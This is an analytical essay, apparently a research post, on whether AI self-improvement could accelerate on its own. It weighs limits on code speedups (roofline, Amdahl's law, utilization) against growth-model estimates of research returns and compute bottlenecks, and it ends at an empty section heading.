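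A speedup can also lead indirectly to a better learning method by letting researchers train large models sooner, provided that such a method exists and somebody tries it. The AlexNet team could see what dropout did for a very large network because they could train one in a week. Ho similarly argues that people could have thought of reasoning training earlier, but they needed large models to find out whether it worked.

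Reaching an ability earlier is itself useful in a feedback loop, because a more capable AI researcher can start work sooner. But reaching one ability doesn't guarantee the means to reach the next. If the next ability needs ten times as much effective compute, and the budget and learning method stay the same, the code needs another tenfold speedup.

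## How far can faster execution of the same computation go?

Better code can't make a chip exceed its peak rate, so the speedup still available depends on how close to that peak a program already runs. A program running at 5 per cent of the peak has room for a tenfold speedup, but one running at 50 per cent can at most double its speed.

### The roofline

A kernel has to do arithmetic and move numbers to and from memory, and it can't finish before the slower of the two. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a 2008 paper, put this into a formula:

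attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

Operational intensity is the number of operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The attainable rate rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak rate, then stays flat.

Nvidia's GB200 chip can perform about 10^16 four-bit operations and move 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, according to *LatentMoE* (2026). A kernel must therefore perform at least 1,250 operations per byte moved to reach the chip's peak speed. A kernel that performs only 250 can reach at most a fifth of that speed, however well it is written.

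Generating text for a single user falls far below that. For each token, the chip reads every weight it needs and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A four-bit weight is half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte, and the chip can't exceed 0.32 per cent of its peak. Serving 100 users together raises the intensity to about 400, ignoring other data, because the chip uses each weight 100 times per read.

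Better code can raise the intensity too. In the GPT-2 test of FlashAttention, the figures for arithmetic and memory traffic imply a rise from about 1.7 to 17 operations per byte. But a kernel has to read its inputs and write its outputs at least once, so its running time has a floor:

shortest time = max(operations / peak rate, bytes / bandwidth)

A speedup over older code doesn't show how close the new code is to the hardware limit. In *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of kernel writing, for example, AI agents produced kernels that ran 2.4 to 19.8 times as fast as simple starting code. A program that starts at 1 per cent of the hardware limit can become 50 times as fast and still reach only half that limit, so Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup is consistent with the roofline. Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring kernels on how much of the gap between a baseline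 and the hardware limit they close.

### The ceiling on a training run

For a whole training run, the comparison with the hardware limit is utilization:

utilization = operations the model needs / (peak rate × running time)

Perfect code would reach 100 per cent of the hardware's peak throughput, so a run that is at 40 per cent can become at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

| Model or system | Year | Utilization | Largest possible speedup |
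|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% | 2.2 |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6 |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% | 2.6 |
| Beam | 2026 | 21% | 4.8 |

The first four rows come from *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's essay on algorithmic progress. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the same range for Llama 3.1. Utilization shows no clear upward trend, which the reply attributes to growing clusters offsetting engineers' work.

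Beam has more room for improvement than its 21 per cent utilization suggests. Reflection AI, which trained it, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that slow restarts lowered average utilization to 18 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into training steps that the final model kept. Multiplying the two gives about 14 per cent, so perfect code, on chips that never failed or did other jobs, would have finished about seven times as fast. Some of this speedup was easy to get. Fixes to fault handling and related software raised the useful share of the time from 73.2 to 92.3 per cent, a 26 per cent gain without faster kernels.

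The maximum speedup also depends on the number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives the GB200's peak in 16-bit arithmetic as 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, a quarter of its four-bit peak. A training run at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak could therefore become ten times as fast with four-bit code that reached the four-bit peak. However, four-bit training isn't quite the same computation, and developers can't repeat the gain many times because a four-bit number has few bits left to remove.

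### Amdahl's law

A new kernel usually speeds up only one part of a run. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law limits how much a run can gain from speeding up only part of it. If a fraction p of the original running time becomes s times faster, the speedup of the whole run can't exceed 1/(1 − p), even if s is infinite, because the rest of the run takes as long as before.

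He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeTrain*, had AI agents write complete training programs from scratch, each for one model on one type of chip. They measured where the computing time went for a model with half a billion parameters, leaving out communication between chips. Applying Amdahl's law to their figures gives:

| Part | Share of time | Whole step if the part is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
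|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 55.9% | 1.39 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| Simple operations on each number | 24.4% | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Attention | 16.6% | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

Nvidia's matrix multiplication kernels already ran at 66 to 82 per cent of the chip's peak, which limits the gains from what looks like the best target. If they ran at 75 per cent, replacing them with perfect kernels would speed up the whole step by only about 16 per cent. When the agents replaced the main matrix and attention kernels with their own, utilization rose from 41.66 to 44.13 per cent.

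The share of training time spent on matrix multiplication varies between models. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts it at about 70 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, but under 50 per cent for the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3. Even if matrix multiplication took no time, DeepSeek-V3's training would therefore be less than twice as fast.

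This version of the law assumes that the parts run one after another. When they overlap, one bad kernel can delay others. Reflection AI found that a kernel for rescaling numbers occupied so much of each chip that communication had to wait, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10 per cent.

### A loop fed by speedups alone

Suppose an AI researcher discovers nothing except ways to speed up the code it runs on, and the chips stay the same. In the first round, it makes the code 1 per cent faster. It can then do slightly more work in the same time, and the extra work leads to a further gain of half a per cent, then a quarter, and so on. The total approaches

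1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ... = 1% / (1 − 0.5) = 2%

The loop is real, because each speedup helps to find the next, but it only doubles the value of the first discovery.

The outcome changes if each round returns at least as much as the one before. In the following table, the code starts at 40 per cent utilization and the gains compound.

| Each round's gain, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|
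| Half as large | Levels off at about 2% faster |
| Nine-tenths as large | Levels off at about 10% faster |
| The same | Reaches the 2.5-fold ceiling in round 93 |
| A tenth larger | Reaches the ceiling in round 25 |
| Twice as large | Reaches the ceiling in round 7 |

Stronger feedback gets the loop to the ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. Solomonoff's speed explosion avoids this problem by assuming that another doubling is always available. With a fixed set of chips running at 40 per cent utilization, there is room for one doubling and about a third of another.

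Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They describe a second way a growth spurt can end, similar to Amdahl's law. If a system has two necessary costs and AI reduces only one of them, the other eventually makes up almost all of the total, and reducing the first further has little effect.

In practice, gains tend to shrink well before utilization reaches 100 per cent. For one of the models in *ForgeTrain*, utilization was 25.0, 36.9, 44.2, 45.2 and 46.1 per cent after 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 accepted rounds of changes. Another program, for a mixture-of-experts model, was still improving when it reached 27.6 per cent. Neither search was a feedback loop, because the new training code didn't speed up the agents that wrote it. The results therefore show how the available speedups run out, but not how much one speedup helps to find another.

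### Raising the level or the growth rate

A 2.5-fold speedup is large compared with the gain from most discoveries in AI, but it happens only once. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, perfect code would put a developer about seven months ahead of the trend. If nothing else changed, that lead would be the same ten years later.

Economists call this a level effect, in which the quantity jumps and then grows at its old rate. A growth effect changes the rate itself. If another discovery raised yearly growth from fivefold to sixfold, the developer who had it would at first be behind the one with perfect code. It would catch up after about five years, and its lead would then widen.

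Self-sustaining acceleration needs a growth rate that keeps rising, and utilization can't produce that, because it stops at 100 per cent.

### More experiments from the same chips

The best objection is that developers can use the saved time for research. Faster code lets them run more experiments, and one of these may lead to a better learning algorithm, a source of improvement with no such obvious limit.

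Speedups could help a lot of research. At the companies that Epoch AI examined, most spending on research and development compute went on work other than the final training runs. Epoch AI says this work tends to use chips less fully, because experiments fail, wait for one another or need debugging. If a laboratory's experiments ran at 15 per cent utilization, raising that to 100 per cent would allow almost seven times as many on the same chips.

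Running more experiments could lead to important discoveries sooner. But a laboratory that goes from 100 experiments a month to almost 700 then stays at that rate. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that predicts AI will speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, describes such gains as "fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experimentation".

A fixed improvement can't by itself turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one, at least in the usual growth models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) derives conditions for acceleration that depend on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and not on the initial amount of compute. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not experiments, but a one-off increase in experiments should work the same way if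 their returns diminish smoothly.

The returns from faster execution may not diminish smoothly. Perhaps 100 experiments a month are slightly too few to make a discovery that would start a loop in which each new learning algorithm helps to find the next. If a speedup allowed enough experiments to make that discovery, it would help start the loop, but the learning algorithms would keep it going.

### New chips

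New generations of chips create opportunities for further speedups in software. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors, the newer of which had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate but the same memory bandwidth. A kernel that performed one operation per byte of data moved from memory ran no faster on the newer processor. Its programmers would have had to raise that ratio above four to reach the newer processor's peak rate.

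Much the same happens now. When Reflection AI moved to a newer generation of Nvidia chips, it found a fault in how an attention kernel handled the layout used in the company's earlier models. The company chose a layout that more kernels supported and found no loss of quality in its tests. AI agents could do this work for every new chip, so useful speedups need not run out.

But the growth then comes from the chips. If chips become 1.4 times as fast each year and agents always bring utilization back to 40 per cent, the code also runs 1.4 times as fast each year. The code would run more slowly without the agents, but it would stop getting faster without new chips, so the growth isn't self-sustaining. AI systems might also design the chips, making chip design part of the loop, but each cycle would then have to wait for factories to make the new chips.

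### Fewer operations for the same answer

The utilization ceiling assumes a fixed number of operations. An algorithm that gets the same answer with fewer operations, such as a faster method of matrix multiplication, can run faster than the ceiling allows. Utilization calculated from the old number of operations might then exceed 100 per cent.

This is a gap in the 2.5-fold argument, but the roofline sets another limit, which is the time needed to move data. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes about 2 × 10^12 operations by the standard method, or 0.8 milliseconds at the GB200's 16-bit peak. Reading both matrices and writing the answer moves 6 × 10^8 bytes, which takes at least 0.075 milliseconds. Even a method that needed no arithmetic would be only about 11 times as fast.

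The limit is looser for larger matrices, and in most cases nobody knows how close a practical algorithm could get to it. The maximum throughput gain is therefore less certain than a utilization figure suggests, but it is still finite for any given computation on given chips.

### Large gains and necessary ones

Faster execution can be valuable even if the possible speedup is limited. He and colleagues estimate that training 10 per cent faster would be worth at least $70 billion a year, a tenth of the roughly $700 billion they give for the industry's AI infrastructure in 2026. That is probably too high, because much of the infrastructure runs finished models instead of training new ones, but even a tenth of their estimate would be $7 billion a year. If a run like Beam's became seven times as fast, the gain would exceed a year's growth in training compute. Gains of this size matter for forecasts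 of the next two years, though they are little help in forecasting the next ten.

Tadepalli's model seems to give efficiency an even larger role. He finds that a self-sustaining loop requires AI systems to take over a growing share of research tasks and also to produce more research from each unit of compute. As they take over more tasks, a fixed stock of chips is spread more thinly, so each task gets less compute. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough either, because the tasks that only people can do would still limit the pace of research.

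His "efficiency" includes faster execution, smaller models that match older ones, and better results from the same compute. He estimates that it grows about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory at 40 per cent utilization could get one year of that growth from perfect code, which would raise utilization to 100 per cent. For the second year, it would need models that learn more from their training or produce better results with the same arithmetic.

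### Shorter rounds

Faster execution can't sustain a loop of AI self-improvement by itself, but it can shorten the steps of a loop that something else sustains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes how much each improvement adds to later research from how long it takes to have that effect. Faster execution mainly reduces the delay.

Suppose a laboratory takes ten months to get from one improved model to the next, with five months spent on computation and five on decisions, data collection and safety tests. Code that runs 2.5 times as fast would cut the computation to two months and the total to seven. Even if computation were instant, the total would still be five months.

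## What would a self-sustaining loop require?

AI self-improvement accelerates on its own only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the next discovery slows it down. Much of the quantitative work on self-improving AI uses a standard model from the economics of innovation to weigh these two effects.

### Research effort and software efficiency

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given stock of chips. Let S be all the research effort that people have put in so far, in something like researcher-years. Both start at 1. One exponent, r, the return to research effort, links them:

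A = S^r

Each doubling of S multiplies A by 2^r, which is 1.41 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 4 if r is 2.

Each doubling of S takes twice as much research as the one before. A field that has used 1,000 researcher-years needs another 1,000 for the next doubling and 2,000 for the one after that. With a constant staff, efficiency therefore grows by a smaller percentage each year, whatever the value of r. AI companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips for experiments.

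The value of r reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Cunningham and colleagues write it as a fraction. If 1 per cent more effort yields 0.7 per cent more improvement each month, and starting from 1 per cent higher efficiency yields 0.3 per cent more improvement, then r = 0.7/(1 − 0.3) = 1.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The effort added each month is then proportional to A, and with suitable units of time

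dS/dt = A

Since S = A^(1/r), calculus gives the growth of efficiency:

dA/dt = r × S^(r − 1) × dS/dt = r × A^(2 − 1/r)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, r × A^(1 − 1/r). If r is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, although A never stops growing. If r is 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, every gain raises the growth rate, and in the model A becomes infinite within a finite time.

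Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use the form dy/dt = y^(1 − β). This is the same equation, apart from a constant that changes the unit of time, if y is A and β = 1/r − 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| r | β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
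|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 24 months | 16 years | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 14 months | 24 months | 57 months |
| 1 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 2 | −0.5 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |

If r is 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, much as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. If r is 0.8, the tenth doubling alone takes nearly five years. Yet the two cases look similar at first, since the second doubling takes 10 months when r is 1.25 and 14 months when it is 0.8. Telling them apart from noisy real-world data could easily take several years.

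The paper by Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors also considers feedback from outside software research. Discoveries in one field can help research in another, and higher output can pay for more research, so a loop can accelerate even if software research alone would slow down. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Infinite growth is physically impossible, so the result is best read as very fast growth until the software or the hardware reaches a limit.

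### Estimating r from past progress

If research effort grows at a steady rate, r is the ratio of two growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

r = log(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / log(yearly growth factor of effort)

If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues use roughly these numbers. Their efficiency figure comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models. For effort, they note that each year the number of staff at leading AI companies has doubled or tripled, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold.

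Published estimates of software progress differ enormously, and r inherits the disagreement:

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.49 | 0.94 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.58 | 1.63 |
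| Epoch AI | 10 | 3.32 | 2.10 |

These five figures show how easily r can be above or below 1. They aren't measurements of r, because effort didn't grow at the same rate in every period.

The estimates of r that Epoch AI's Anson Ho collected from the literature also fall on both sides of 1. In a 2025 Forethought report on whether automated research would cause a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that such estimates rest on a conservative figure of threefold software progress a year. Ho agrees, and replacing that figure with his own guess of tenfold would roughly double r.

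Another of Ho's criticisms has the opposite effect. The usual models credit research effort with all software progress, but some of it came from training a few good methods, such as the transformer, with ever more compute. Suppose that half of a threefold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from growing compute budgets. Research then accounts for a 1.73-fold gain, and r falls from 1 to 0.5. Ho can't say which correction is larger. He leans against an explosion because he expects a shortage of compute to hold research back, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

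Effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, criticise the usual proxies, such as counts of research papers or the staff of a single laboratory. A laboratory also learns from work done elsewhere, which a count of its staff leaves out. If its staff triples each year while the whole field's only doubles, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 1 using the laboratory's staff and 1.58 using the field's. Ho and Whitfill find the evidence for an r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommend experiments to settle the question.

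All these figures also come from a time when people did most of the research. Using them to forecast a self-sustaining loop assumes that r stays the same when AI takes over the research.

### Three effects in one loop

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, replaces this assumption with two effects that one could try to measure. The loop accelerates if

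(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. One of the factors is r, the return to research. The simple model implicitly assumes that the other two multiply to 1. If they multiplied to only 0.7, an r of 1.2 would give an overall product of 0.84, and progress would slow even though r is above 1.

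The response of capability to efficiency is the best-measured of the three. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index from Epoch AI. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles. They assume that doubling efficiency raises the score by the same amount, which gives an elasticity of about 6.5 in their units.

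With r set to 1, the remaining factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research output by more than about 15 per cent.

Researchers know least about this response of research effort to capability. Studies of how much AI helps engineers don't usually report the AI's capability on a comparable scale. They also tend to measure how much faster people finish their own tasks, but total research output rises by less because research needs experiments as well as labour.

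The economists nevertheless make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

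4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would come to between 2 and 4 per cent a point. To reach 15 per cent a point over the same range, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

### How much weight the threshold can bear

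The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on the inputs. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and effort threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would then exceed it, but the 2 to 4 per cent estimate would not.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the first eight points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, and say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

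Another method uses a company's research spending to estimate how research effort responds to AI capability. It assumes the company spends sensibly, buying each input until a further dollar on any of them would be equally useful. The share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, expressed as a fraction, then equals the percentage by which research output would rise if the company ran 1 per cent more of them. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that an extra index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more compute for running AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the budget share gives the percentage rise in research effort per index point.

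If a fifth of the budget were spent on running AI researchers, an extra point would add only 3 to 6 per cent to research output. Reaching 15 per cent would take about half the budget at the upper end of that range and more than the whole budget at the lower end. On this calculation, the loop looks clearly too weak to sustain itself for now. But nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

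### Why the economists leave the question open

Cunningham and colleagues don't predict a long acceleration. In their note for METR, two of them list ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. But they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Some of the evidence that the loop would fizzle out comes from agents that try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents find improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levels off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors, by comparison, cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent speedup. If AI researchers exhaust the easy discoveries this quickly, running more researchers adds little. But this was only one task, and a more capable model might find improvements that the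 agents missed.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. That would be enough to keep the algorithms improving unless further progress required a discovery that is hard to check. An optimiser might also happen to find a method that learns from very few examples, which would extend the gains to other kinds of work.

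Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with human researchers' choices. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Forecasters were more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025 whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave it 8 per cent.

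### Both kinds of gain in the same equation

The equation A = S^r doesn't depend on how an improvement works. A kernel that lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers doubles A, and so does a training method that produces equally good researchers from half the compute, if the developer can turn the saving into research. The growth model alone therefore can't show that better learning algorithms sustain a loop but faster code doesn't.

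The difference comes from how long r can stay high. Suppose code runs at 40 per cent utilization. To keep r at 1, the next doubling of research effort would have to raise utilization to 80 per cent, and the one after that to 160 per cent, which is impossible. A more realistic pattern might be that each doubling of effort closes half the remaining gap:

| Doublings of effort | Utilization | Speedup from the last doubling | r over that doubling |
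|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | – |
| 1 | 70% | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 1.09 | 0.12 |

Past data also suggest low returns. If the effort that went into faster code tripled each year, as research effort in general did, the 1.1-fold yearly rise in utilization implies an r of only about 0.09 for this work. This estimate leaves out the work of keeping up with new chips and larger clusters, but those chips came from outside the loop.

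Faster code can still raise a loop above the threshold for a while. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of running models separately from that of training them, and the two feedback effects add together. If the loop through better training has a strength of 0.8 and more efficient inference adds 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If the 0.3 came entirely from faster kernels, it would shrink towards zero as the kernels approached the hardware limit, and the total would fall back towards 0.8. Inference can also become more efficient because smaller models learn to do the same work, and that part of the gain could last much longer.

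### How much room learning algorithms have

Improvement in learning algorithms has a limit too. A training run that takes 10^27 operations can't become more than 10^27 times as efficient, since even a perfect method would need at least one operation. The practical limit is surely much lower, but nobody knows where it is.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in a Forethought research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten-trillion-fold. They start from the human brain, which they estimate performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, or roughly 10^15 a second for 30 years. They then guess that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train, assuming that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would match the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were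 as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement.

The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they take in is poor learning material. The brain also evolved through blind search, within the limits of biology. Davidson guesses that improving on all this could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

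One of these inputs is out of date. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, a hundredth of the assumed figure. By the same reasoning, the gap to the brain shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three, and the total becomes 7 to 15.

The larger part of the estimate, the room for improvement beyond the brain's efficiency, is also the less certain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related study from 2025, Davidson said he had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain's efficiency, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. He called the estimates especially speculative and acknowledged that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in his simulations.

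Even so, the gap between the two kinds of improvement is vast:

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster execution, starting from 40% utilization | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| More efficient chips of the current type | about 200-fold | 8 |
| Better software, with the updated figure for GPT-6 | 10^7 to 10^15 | 23 to 50 |

Even if the lower end of the software estimate were 10,000 times too high, a 1,000-fold gain, or about ten doublings, would remain.

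### A theorem about limits and a judgement about returns

The claim that only better learning algorithms could keep a loop going has two parts, that faster computation couldn't do it and that better algorithms could. The first part is more certain, and is close to a theorem. If A can't exceed some ceiling, then r must fall below 1 as effort keeps growing, and the acceleration ends. Faster execution of a given computation on given chips has such a ceiling, and in practice it is near.

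The same theorem applies to learning algorithms, so neither kind of gain could sustain acceleration forever. People usually mean that better learning could sustain it long enough to transform AI. Whether it can depends on how far away the ceiling is and how quickly returns fall on the way there. A method that raises the scaling exponent or makes a new ability possible might keep returns high, but nothing in the growth model guarantees that anyone will find a series of such methods.

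Having a lot of room to improve software is of little use if r is too low. Suppose software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude and the first doubling took a year. A loop would achieve all of that improvement in less than eight years if r stayed at 1.25, but would need more than 9,000 years if r stayed at 0.8.

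## Can better algorithms keep coming without more compute?

In the growth model, chips matter only because they run AI researchers. Real AI research also uses chips to test ideas, and a discovery about learning improves a model only once someone uses it in training. If further progress requires ever more compute for experiments or training, a loop driven by better learning algorithms could stall long before the algorithms reach a limit.

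Most forecasts leave out limits on the compute available for experiments and training. Progress accelerates by itself in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, for example, but his model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Including those limits could only lower that share.

### Replacing experiments with researchers

A laboratory's elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which its compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute and the laboratory responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2, because 2² = 4. If each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, compute per researcher stays the same and σ is 0.

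Now suppose that AI multiplies the research labour, L, while the compute for experiments, K, stays the same. A standard formula for research output is

F = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

or √(K × L) when σ is exactly 1. If K and L both start at 1, extra labour raises output as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
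| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, so a fixed amount of compute limits output however many researchers are added. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for missing experiments.

### Two answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year. They combined staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and estimated training compute, and assumed that each company had chosen the cheapest mix of people and compute.

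The basic version of the model uses raw compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

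Both results come from the same pattern, in which compute took a growing share of the companies' research spending. The basic version prices compute by the arithmetic operation. That price fell sharply relative to wages, so the companies were switching to the input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace people. The other version uses the price of a single frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so fast. In that version, the companies spent a growing share on the input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with people.

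Neither version is clearly right. The basic version uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The experiments version depends heavily on a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

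Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they used only DeepMind's data or only the years from 2020. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the basic estimate fell to 0.89. This is slightly on the complements side of the threshold, though the margin of error includes 1.

### What the elasticity does to the loop

If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r, the return to research effort, exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments eventually limits research output, and progress can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. But if discoveries did get easier in this way, a constant team of human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

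When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but less than it would if compute grew too. Working through this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. Labour then accounts for only a third of the return, so r would have to exceed 3. Their central estimate of r for language models is about 1.9, or about 0.6 after adjusting for labour's share.

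*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this matters with a calculation. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields and assume full automation with no shortage of compute. Under these assumptions, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks. With the same estimates but a two-thirds share for compute, each doubling takes about 46 per cent longer than the one before, and the ninth takes more than seven years.

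### Ideas that work only in small tests

How much compute an experiment needs depends on whether a small test can replace a large one, and often it can't. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Scaling laws forecast fairly well how a single recipe will perform with more compute, but they are less helpful for choosing between two recipes, which takes more precision. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−0.15, and small experiments get the difference between two recipes' exponents wrong by 0.005. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the error grows to about 5 per cent of the reducible loss, which is equivalent to a 1.36-fold difference in compute. Many real refinements to the transformer improve efficiency by less than that, so the error could easily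 make the worse recipe look better.

Patel and Han may have seen a reversal of this kind. The GPT-NeoX training recipe beat the older GPT-2 recipe at budgets between 10^17 and about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, but did worse at 10^19. They suggest that noise in the benchmark could explain the reversal. Telling a real reversal from noise takes repeated runs, which also use compute.

Small tests can also miss good ideas, because a method that scales better may perform worse at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a laboratory short of compute could therefore fail to discover such a method, and would also be unable to benefit fully from it.

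### Cheaper and cleverer experiments

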